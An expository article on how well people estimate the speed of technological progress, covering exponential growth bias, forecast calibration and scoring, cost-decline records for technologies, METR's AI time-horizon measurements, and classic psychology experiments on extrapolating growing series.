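# How accurately the public judges the speed of technological progress, and how people revise their judgments

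## Growth rates, forecasts and what it means to be calibrated

A machine that improves by 50% a year will be about 3,300 times better after 20 years, because each year's gain builds on all the gains before it. If it gained half of its original performance each year instead, it would be only 11 times better. Most people guess far too low when asked to estimate compound growth, an error that psychologists call exponential growth bias. In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked 82 people in the United States how much $1 in a bank account earning 50% a year would be worth after 20 years. Of these, 97.6% guessed too low, and the typical guess was around $40.

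Other questions have no agreed answer, such as whether a computer can already translate as well as a person, or no answer yet, such as when one will be able to do most people's jobs. People still act on their answers. A student who picks a profession is betting on what machines will do for decades after graduation, and a voter who expects a technology in 2060 has little reason to want a law about it now. Managers who do not know what current technology can do will adopt it late, Meikle argues, and a good forecast matters more where adoption has to wait for new laws or infrastructure. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) similarly argues that a government that can fund only a few energy technologies needs to know which are improving fastest, because one that starts far behind can overtake the rest. The paper expected solar panels to do so within 10 to 20 years.

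### Steady growth, and growth that changes

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises, or a cost falls, in a year. If the percentage stays the same each year, the growth is exponential, and each year adds more than the last. Exponential growth can be slow, as it is for savings that earn 2% interest. After *n* years at a rate *r*, the quantity is (1 + *r*)ⁿ times its starting value. It doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) years, which is called the doubling time.

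| Growth rate | Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 50% a year | 1.7 years | 7.6 times | 58 times | 3,325 times |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 32 times | 1,024 times | 1,048,576 times |

Over long periods, a small error in the growth rate produces a large error in the result. Someone who thinks a 50% annual growth rate is 45%, but calculates correctly from there, will get about half the right answer after 20 years.

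The rates of change of real technologies cover much of the range in this table. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) used cost records for 51 products and technologies. On average, the cost of wind turbines fell by about 4% a year, that of solar modules by 11% and that of transistors by 39%. After twenty years at those rates, a wind turbine would cost a little under half what it did at the start, a solar module about an eleventh and a transistor roughly one 20,000th. Lafond and colleagues call any steady percentage change of this kind "Moore's law". The name more often refers to the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, or about 41% growth a year.

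No real quantity grows exponentially for ever. Many follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling. *Technological Forecasting* warns against naive extrapolation because the early part of the curve gives almost no sign of the ceiling. Suppose one machine improves by 50% a year without limit, and another starts out at nearly the same pace but can never become more than 1,000 times better than it was at the start. On the standard S-curve formula (the logistic), the first is 7.6 times better after five years and the second 7.5 times. After ten years the figures are 58 and 55, and after 20 they are 3,325 and 769. So a person who gives a low figure for a real technology may have miscalculated the compounding or may expect a ceiling, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

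Growth can also speed up. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anyone who knew the old rate and projected it correctly would have underestimated the company's progress.

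### Four judgments that people confuse

The phrase "underestimating progress" does not distinguish between four judgments that a person can get right or wrong separately: what a technology can do now, how fast it has improved, what a known rate of improvement implies for the future, and when the technology will reach some milestone.

People can underestimate what machines are already able to do. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in what year computers or robots had managed or would manage each of 12 tasks. Machines had already done four of them, including beating humans in an image-matching contest (2015) and beating professional poker players (2017). The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030, so most respondents thought machines had yet to do them.

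But the present state of a technology is sometimes disputed. METR rates AI models by their "time horizon", the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would take. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's margin of error on the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the whole series. The test tasks have clear right answers, unlike most real work, and Naam points to data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks than the tests suggest. A respondent who rates AI well below METR's numbers could therefore be right about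 how it performs in real work, even if they are wrong about the tests.

The past rate of improvement is even harder to judge. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubles about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, which means that it more than triples each year. Lee's figures for the period from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 give a doubling every 4.7 months, or every 5.6 or 3.5 months at the two ends of METR's margin for the later model. Laypeople can hardly be blamed for not knowing a number that changes this much with the choice of years. Researchers at least track progress in AI. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports reliable measurements for just over 30 fields and has to infer the rates for the hundreds of others from patents.

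The bank-account question is about where a known growth rate leads. It has one right answer and requires no knowledge of any technology, so it is convenient for laboratory studies. But it leaves out most of what makes real forecasting hard.

To say when a milestone will arrive, a person needs some view on all of the above and on how much the milestone requires. Meikle expected lay people to give later dates than AI experts, but they didn't. One question asked for the year by which there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median lay answer was 2040, against 2045 for the experts. For the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation, the lay median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The comparison is rough, because Meikle took the experts'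 answers from older surveys (the Turing test group had all attended a 2009 conference). Still, people from the same online pool underrated the machines of the day and greatly underestimated compound growth, yet named dates no later than the experts'. They probably didn't get those dates by calculating growth.

The mismatch can appear within a single survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 to two questions about METR's time horizon, this time for tasks that a model completes with 80% success. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the AI experts' 3.4 hours. But the public's median date for reaching 8 hours was 2037, while the experts' was 2030. The public's two medians imply that the horizon would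 double in about eight months, then take seven or eight years to double again. The experts' medians also imply a slowdown, to a doubling every three years or so. Someone who looked only at the first question would have concluded that the public and the experts agreed. These are group medians, though, and perhaps few individuals held exactly this pair of views.

### Accuracy, bias and calibration

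Accuracy is closeness to the truth and bias is error that leans in one direction, so a biased group of guesses can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose a machine passed some milestone in 2020. Three people had guessed 2008, 2020 and 2032. Their guesses show no bias as a group, because the early one cancels the late one, but they missed by eight years on average. Three others had guessed 2022, 2023 and 2024. Their guesses were all late, but they missed by only three years on average.

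*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that prove true equals the probability the person gave them. For example, 80% of the statements given an 80% probability should turn out true. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, the person is underconfident. One wrong forecast doesn't show poor calibration, because someone who says 80% expects to be wrong one time in five. Judging calibration therefore takes many forecasts, which is difficult for technological progress because milestones are few and some are decades away.

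For numbers and dates, researchers usually ask for a range. If someone gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, such as the length of the Nile or the population of a city, 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. Typically about 10 do. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) puts the usual success rate at around half, and *Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy) puts it below half. Weather forecasters are a well-known exception when they state the chance of an event, which Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected was due to years of daily practice.

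There is some sense in giving narrow ranges. A range of 1 million to 1 billion for the population of the United Kingdom is certain to be right but almost useless to the listener. Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people give up some accuracy in order to be informative, and that this explains much of the apparent overconfidence. That may well be so, but the stated 90% confidence is still too high, and a reader who plans around the range will be wrong just as often, whatever the reason for its narrowness.

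A range also shows how uncertain its author was. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster had put the time horizon at the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of it being under 15 hours and the same chance of it being over 40. That is a 60% range, so a calibrated forecaster would expect two in five such ranges to miss the outcome. A model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours appeared early in the year, and the forecaster then thought the whole range was too low. That is a judgment about bias, and assessing the forecaster's calibration would take many more ranges.

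In looser use, "well calibrated" means free of systematic error, so that judgments are neither too fast nor too slow on the whole. Only this looser sense can apply to someone who says "2040" without giving a probability.

### Lay forecasters and the groups beside them

A lay forecast is a prediction by someone with no special knowledge of the technology and no training in forecasting. The same person can be lay on one topic and expert on another. McKenzie and colleagues gave 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry, so that each group was expert on one half and lay on the other. Participants gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but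 were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Experts' ranges contained the right answer 44% of the time and novices' 41%. On questions about quantities the experts did somewhat better, at 43% against 36%, but still fell far short of 90%. Experts were therefore more accurate than novices but hardly better calibrated. Other students, asked to predict the results for the percentage questions, thought the experts' ranges would contain the right answer about 75% of the time.

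Studies of technology usually compare the public with domain experts, who know the field, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, regardless of how much they know about the subject. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts on AI and surveys them every month. It also surveys superforecasters and the general public.

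Neither group's forecasts can be treated as the truth. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. Both also underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. An expert can also expect a technology too early. Around 2017, Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely cited AI textbook, when driverless cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who claimed to be more pessimistic than most experts, said probably not until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 people on Mechanical Turk was 2055. At the end of 2025, human drivers still covered nearly all of those miles.

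## How estimates and revisions are scored, and how accurate anyone could be

The same answers can look very accurate or very inaccurate depending on how a researcher scores them. Suppose ten people answer Meikle's bank-account question, whose correct answer is $3,325. Nine say $40 and the tenth says $33,000. Their average is $3,336, only $11 too high, but each person's answer is off by more than a factor of nine.

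### Scoring an estimate

The simplest measure is the share of people whose answer falls below the truth, which is 90% in this example. It would be about 50% in a group equally likely to guess too high or too low. One extreme guess hardly affects it. But a guess of $3,300 counts the same as a guess of $40, so the share shows the direction of a group's error but not its size.

Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the truth, or $3,285 for a guess of $40. It works well enough for quantities that vary little, such as people's heights, but it is misleading for growing quantities because it rises with the true value even when people err by the same proportion. The table shows this for someone who always guesses half the right answer.

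| Years at 50% growth | True value of $1 | Guess | Absolute error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7.59 | $3.80 | $3.80 | −0.69 |
| 10 | $57.67 | $28.83 | $28.83 | −0.69 |
| 20 | $3,325 | $1,663 | $1,663 | −0.69 |

The absolute error is more than 400 times larger at 20 years than at five, though the person is no worse at the task. A researcher who looked only at that column might conclude that people judge growth less accurately over long periods. With falling costs, the absolute error shrinks over time, so the same person seems to improve. Absolute error also has a limit for underestimates but not for overestimates. Nobody can guess less than zero, so an underestimate of the bank balance can miss by at most $3,325.

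Log error is the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. It is zero for an exact estimate and negative for one that is too low. An estimate of half the true value has a log error of −0.69 and one of double has +0.69, whatever the size of the quantity. The $40 guess has a log error of −4.42. The ten people's average log error is −3.75, which corresponds to a guess of $78 and describes the group far better than $3,336 does.

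Dividing a log error by the logarithm of the yearly factor of change also converts it into years. For someone who says $40, 4.42 divided by the logarithm of 1.5 is 10.9, so they are about 11 years behind the account. An estimate of half the true value is 1.7 years behind if the quantity grows by 50% a year, but 35 years behind if it grows by 2%. When the estimate is a date, researchers can count the years between the forecast and the event. The logarithm of 2040 divided by 2030 would be meaningless because the calendar's starting point is arbitrary.

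The usual score for ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the truth. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, obtained 90% ranges by asking people for a low number with a 5% chance of being too high and a high number with a 5% chance of being too low. If someone gives ten such ranges and seven contain the truth, their coverage is 70%. Ten ranges are too few to prove overconfidence, though, because a calibrated person would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. Coverage also ignores width, so someone could score exactly 90% by giving nine ranges from zero to a trillion and one that is sure to be wrong.

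Surveying more people doesn't solve the problem if they all forecast the same thing. If 1,000 people give a range for the price of solar panels in 2030, one surprise in the market can make nearly all of them wrong. The form of the question can also affect how certain people appear. Across five studies, Prims and Moore found that older people were more certain than younger people when they spread probabilities over a list of possible answers, but not when they gave the two ends of a range.

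For events that either happen or don't, forecasters mostly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.64. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some papers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

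Because the Brier score squares errors, people can expect their best (lowest) score when they report what they actually believe. Someone who believes a milestone has an 80% chance can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying 80%, but 0.20 by saying either 60% or 100%. A person can still get a good score with little knowledge. If one milestone in five arrives on time, someone who says 20% for every milestone is calibrated and scores 0.16 without knowing which ones are more likely to be on time. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

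### Scoring a change of mind

In an experiment on revising beliefs, people answer a question, see some information and answer again. The updating weight is the share of the gap that they close:

updating weight = (revised belief − first belief) / (information − first belief)

Suppose someone expects a milestone in 2060, learns that the median expert expects it in 2040, and revises their estimate to 2055. They have moved 5 of the 20 years toward the expert estimate, so the weight they gave it is 0.25. The weight is 0 if they ignore the expert estimate, 1 if they adopt it, and negative if they move away from it.

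The ratio is unreliable when the first belief was already close to the information. Someone who starts at 2042 and moves to 2045 after hearing "2040" gets a weight of −1.5, though three years is a trivial change for a forecast of this kind. A few such people can badly distort an average, and the weight is undefined for anyone who started at 2040. The weight also depends on the scale. Someone who guessed $40 for the bank account, heard the answer of $3,325 and raised their guess to $400 closed 11% of the gap in dollars but 52% in logarithms.

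People whose own evidence is as good as the new information and independent of it should move only halfway toward it, so full acceptance, a weight of 1, is not always ideal. It can even make a forecast worse. Someone who had changed their forecast for driverless cars from 2055 to 2025, the early end of Stuart Russell's estimate, would have had a weight of 1 and a date that has since proved wrong.

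A researcher also can't tell much from a weight of 0.5 about why the person revised their answer. They may have learned something about the technology. They may have anchored on the number, meaning that their answer moved towards it merely because they had just seen it. Or they may have guessed what the researcher was hoping for and obliged. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to add a group that sees an irrelevant number, a second round weeks later, or a related question that the information bears on but doesn't answer. A group that answers twice without receiving any information is also useful, because people's answers vary even when they have learned nothing new.

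### Answers that are hard to score

Some people answer "never" when asked for the date a technology will arrive. Suppose five people answer 2030, 2040, 2060, never and never. If the researcher drops the last two, the median is 2040. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median is 2060 and there is no mean. If a study doesn't state how it handled these answers, its median could be off by decades. Dropping them makes the public seem to expect the technology sooner than it does.

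People also tend to answer in round years. The lay and expert medians from Meikle's survey all ended in 0 or 5. If 49 people in a hundred say 2040 and 51 say 2050, the median is 2050, but it drops to 2040 if two people switch from 2050 to 2040. If many people instead bring their expectation forward by a year or two but still round to 2050, the median doesn't change.

Online participants earn little and have good reason to hurry. In their first study, Prims and Moore paid 50 cents and turned away anyone who couldn't repeat two facts from the instructions. They still discarded 21 of the 204 completed responses, 11 of them because the same person seemed to have taken part twice. Participants guessed the weights of people in photographs, which they couldn't look up, and earned lottery tickets under a rule that, much like the Brier score, rewarded honest probabilities. Few of these precautions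 work for technology forecasts, because anyone can look up the present state of a technology and researchers can't pay for accurate forecasts about 2060 until that year arrives.

When people know a quantity only roughly, their estimates also tend to fall nearer the middle of the range than the true values do. Prims and Moore asked people how many of their ten guesses had been close enough to count. When the margin was 3 pounds, few guesses succeeded and people overestimated their score by 1.3 points on average. When it was 40 pounds, most succeeded and people underestimated by 1.9. In the same way, people with only a rough idea of how fast technologies improve should guess too low for the fastest and too high for the slowest, even if they have no special blindness to growth. A survey that asks only about fast-moving technologies can't show whether low guesses come from such a blindness or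 just from rough knowledge.

Milestones are often unclear, and small changes in wording can shift the dates people give. "When will AI be able to do a day's work?" could refer to a well-defined programming exercise that takes eight hours or to everything an experienced employee does in a workday, so one respondent could say 2026 and another 2040, and both could be right.

Because the outcomes for distant milestones aren't known yet, many researchers compare the public's estimates with those of experts, which measures agreement rather than accuracy. Farmer and Lafond warn in *How predictable is technological progress?* that experts share the same information, follow one another and may have vested interests. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Judged by those forecasts, a member of the public who had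 guessed the true cost would have seemed too pessimistic by the same factor.

### What past costs reveal about future costs

Even an unbiased forecaster will make errors, because technologies improve faster in some years than in others and nobody can foresee which. Farmer and Lafond measured how large these errors are. They took yearly cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. For each of the remaining 53, they started from past dates, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, projected it forward and compared the projection with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

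Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

next year's log cost = this year's log cost + μ + a random shock

The drift, μ, is the technology's usual yearly change, and σ is the typical size of the shocks. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line, and errors build up over time.

Two things go wrong in a forecast made τ years ahead from m years of data. First, τ new shocks arrive, each with variance σ², and together they contribute σ²τ. Second, the forecaster knows the drift only from m noisy years. The variance of that estimate is σ²/m, and projecting it over τ years multiplies it by τ². The total is

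error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For solar modules, σ is 0.15. With ten years of data, a forecast ten years ahead has a variance of 0.0225 × (10 + 10) = 0.45, so one standard deviation is 0.67 in log terms, or a factor of about two. If the cost has been falling by roughly 10% a year, the best forecast is that it will drop to 37% of its present level in ten years. The range within one standard deviation is 19% to 72%, which corresponds to yearly falls of 15% and 3%, and about a third of outcomes will fall outside it. Unlimited past data would remove only the error in estimating the trend, and one standard deviation would still be a factor of 1.6.

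The squared errors of real forecasts were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. After allowing for this, the model matched the errors well, and the factor in the example rises to about two and a half. The method may also look slightly more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving, and a forecaster in the past couldn't have done that.

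Projections up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias toward faster or slower progress. Further ahead, technologies tended to improve a little more slowly than projected, although few records are long enough to test this. A person who continued a trend slightly less steeply than the data suggested would therefore have had some justification.

Even if 90% of people in a survey forecast a technology's progress too low, their forecasts may have been sensible, and the technology may have improved unusually fast that decade. The same result on the bank-account question would mean they had made a mistake. Only results for many technologies, or over many periods, can separate bias from luck.

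The technologies also improved at very different speeds. The median yearly fall in cost among the 53 was about 7%, and 48 of them fell by no more than about 11%. The other five were laser diodes (30%), memory chips (36%), transistors (39%), hard disks (44%) and DNA sequencing (57%). The costs of milk and electric cookers fell by about 2% a year. Among the 13 excluded technologies, crude oil and petrol showed almost no trend, and nuclear electricity became about 14% more expensive each year. The sample isn't representative, because Farmer and Lafond took whatever records they could find, and more than half are for chemicals. Costs also don't reflect improvements in quality, which were large for televisions. Still, someone who assumed that everything gets 10% cheaper each year would have been too optimistic about most of the list and far too pessimistic about computing.

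Technologies that improved faster also tended to improve less steadily. In these data, σ rises by about 0.76 for each unit of the improvement rate, so a technology with a log rate of 0.5, like the transistor, would typically have a σ of about 0.4, though the transistor's own σ was only 0.24. With σ = 0.4, the ten-year example gives a factor of six.

### The length of task an AI model can complete

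*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known record of AI progress. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. A model then attempts each task several times. Its success rate falls as the tasks take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time.

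A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than they do. Its chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

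The human times are a weak point because the testers were new to each task, so they probably took longer than someone who knew the project. If every human time were twice what it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would change only if the exaggeration differed between short and long tasks. It might differ, because METR had timed people on just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human sample is so small and biased, and the tasks so artificial, that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. These are good reasons to distrust the hours as a measure of real jobs, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels.

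METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. It is about seven months for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17. The estimate also depends on the tasks used. METR's older task set gave 165 days for the period since 2023, or a factor of 4.6 a year. Published horizons for a single model also differ. Those for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, are 94, about 110 and 121 minutes.

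Access to a company's internal evidence doesn't settle how fast it is progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

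Forecasts of the horizon are correspondingly uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a forecast of 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend's figure of a little under 20 hours, to allow for the possibility that growth had sped up. The 60% range around the forecast implies a standard deviation of a factor of about 1.8. For solar modules, the simple formula gives that much uncertainty only for forecasts eight or nine years ahead.

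One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts eight doublings of the horizon from GPT-4 to a figure of 17 hours in April 2026. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the original test could no longer be used to score a forecast of 24 hours for December.

### Exponential or S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They used the 15 models that had each been state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their best-fitting S-curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, after which each month adds less than the one before. It missed the models' time horizons by about 5 minutes on average (root mean squared error), compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

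That comparison depends on the choice between absolute and log error. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizon in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm. In squared minutes, a curve that put GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes at zero would add 29 to the total error, while one that missed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by only 10% would add about 300. The early models, which supply most of the evidence for steady doubling, therefore have almost no effect on the fitted curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves minimise different errors. Logarithms seem the better choice, because the uncertainty of the measurements grows with the horizon.

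METR rejects the S-curve because it sees no slowdown in the data, and because a fit to the early part of such a curve can put the ceiling almost anywhere. Ge and colleagues agree that the data alone can't rule out either shape. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are, without offering a rigorous one of their own.

Later measurements still count heavily against their simple curve. A logistic S-curve reaches its inflection point at exactly half its ceiling, and the inflection date fell between the releases of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. METR's figures at the time were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 for GPT-5, so the ceiling had to be between about three and five hours. The newer task set raises those figures to 121 and 214 minutes, and the ceiling to seven hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared,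 measured 12 hours. That figure's margin of error was too wide for it to be decisive alone, but the 17-hour measurement in April makes the curve very hard to defend.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. The first curve begins to flatten in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They prove, for a simplified case, that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one flattens. On this view, progress continues as long as new breakthroughs arrive. The model's projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026, so the spring measurements could not test it.

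The evidence since July points to continued growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November results from a test with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

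Records from real work also show growth, but at a much lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam, however, emphasises that in these data the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

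An October guess that AI had a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task would be too low by a factor of four if scored against METR's April figure, but slightly too high if scored against OpenAI's own records.

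## Laboratory tasks: continuing a growing series

In laboratory tasks, researchers invent the growing series, so they know exactly what the correct answer is. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) was the first published experiment of this kind in psychology. Participants saw how pollution had risen over the five years up to 1974 and had to predict its level in 1979. A typical series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, which is growth of 172% a year, and five more steps lead to about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

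Researchers have cited the experiment hundreds of times, but its design leaves room for other explanations. One problem is that the cut-off, half the right answer, is less generous than it sounds. Someone who takes the growth to be 137% a year instead of 172%, a fairly small misreading of five numbers, ends up at half the right answer even if they compound it perfectly. To end up at a tenth, a person has to continue the series at only 72% a year. So the two-thirds who fell below a tenth are much better evidence of a real misperception than the 90% who fell below half.

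The series also has more than one legitimate continuation. Taking the differences between neighbouring numbers gives 4, 13, 35 and 93. Repeating this step gives 9, 22 and 58, then 13 and 36, and finally 23. If the 23 stays constant, the figure for 1979 is 4,353. This rule, a fourth-degree polynomial, fits all five numbers exactly, and participants had to find the rule for themselves. An answer of 4,353 would have counted as too low by a factor of five.

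Pollution that rises by 172% a year multiplies by about 148 every five years, which can't go on for long. A participant who expected the rise to slow down was thinking sensibly about pollution, even if their answer didn't fit the number series.

### What later experiments ruled out

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, dealt with two of these problems. They asked 128 psychology students at the University of Leiden what value a series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", so expecting a slowdown was no longer a good reason to give a low answer. They also tested whether people continue a series by the polynomial rule, as the psychologist Jones had proposed.

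The test relied on showing the same rise, from 3 to 148, as three, five or seven numbers. A polynomial through more points climbs faster, so students who followed that rule should have given higher answers when they saw more numbers. Their answers fell instead. The table compares the polynomial predictions with the typical answers implied by the equation that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to their results. The exponential answer is about 8,100 in every row. (It is lower than in the 1975 experiment because Wagenaar and Timmers counted four steps ahead, not five.)

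| Numbers shown | Polynomial prediction | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 |

The polynomial rule could explain the answers to the three-number series but not to the other two series. The typical student given five numbers didn't even reach 520, the result of adding the last yearly gain of 93 four more times.

The students also barely responded to how fast a series was growing. When a series had five numbers and grew by 172% a step, they multiplied the last number by about 3, but the correct multiplier was 55. In the fastest series, which grew by almost 400% a step, they multiplied the last number by about 3.5, but the correct multiplier was 600. They seem to have expected a large answer and settled on roughly the same idea of "large" each time.

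Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth from the first few differences in a series. Those differences shrink when more numbers fill the same interval, which would explain why extra data made the answers worse. It would also explain why Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in the earlier *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found considerably smaller errors when a series fell, so that the largest differences came first. About a quarter of the participants who saw falling numbers extrapolated them correctly.

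Students in the 1978 experiment had only 20 seconds for each problem. Twelve of the 16 problems were fillers, made by adding about 100, 200 or 300 to every number of an exponential series. Adding 100 turns 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 into 103, 107, 120, 155, 248, which looks like much slower growth. A student who had just worked through several of these may have kept estimating cautiously on the four problems that counted. The task therefore accounts for some of the error, though it is hard to believe that the fillers alone could reduce 8,100 to 440.

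Keren (1984), replying to Jones in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, called the underestimation well documented but the mental computation behind it unclear. He sided with Wagenaar's view that people recognise exponential growth but continue it at too low a rate. The best evidence for that view comes from experiments in which participants estimated a value for each future year in turn. They multiplied by the same factor at every step, as in exponential growth, but the factor was far too small.

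### Two formulas for the error

Economists have described the same error with two simple formulas, which Schonger and Sele (2021) compare in *Intuition and exponential growth*. Both are "as-if" models, which predict the answers people give but are not meant to describe how people arrive at them.

Stango and Zinman's formula has one parameter, θ (theta). If a quantity grows at a rate *i* for *t* periods, the person believes it will have multiplied by

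(1 + *i*)^((1 − θ)*t*)

A person with θ = 0 estimates growth exactly right. With θ = 0.4, the person compounds correctly but as though only 60% of the time had passed, so they estimate a savings account's balance after 20 years as if it had grown for 12. With θ = 1, the person expects no growth.

In Levy and Tasoff's formula, the belief is a mixture of compound growth and straight-line growth:

α(1 + *i*)^*t* + (1 − α)(1 + *it*)

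An α of 1 means the estimate is exactly right, and an α of 0 means it follows a straight line, as if the account earned interest only on the original deposit.

At 10% a year for 20 years, $1 grows to $6.73, and the straight-line answer is $3.00. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, someone with α = 0.5 answers halfway between them, at $4.86. In Stango and Zinman's formula, someone with θ = 0.5 answers $2.59, the correct balance after ten years, and someone with θ = 0.42 answers $3.00. Levy and Tasoff's formula gives no answers below the straight line, so it doesn't fit the Leiden students, whose answers fell below even a straight continuation of the last gain. With the usual limits on θ and α, neither formula covers people who guess too high.

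A useful parameter should stay roughly the same when the growth rate changes, and Schonger and Sele's own experiment can be used to check this. On 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, they asked 116 students at Swiss universities, none of them in mathematics, science or engineering, how many infections a hypothetical country with 974 would have in 30 days. At 9% growth a day, the right answer was about 12,900 and the median answer was 5,000. At 26% a day, the right answer was about a million and the median was 15,000.

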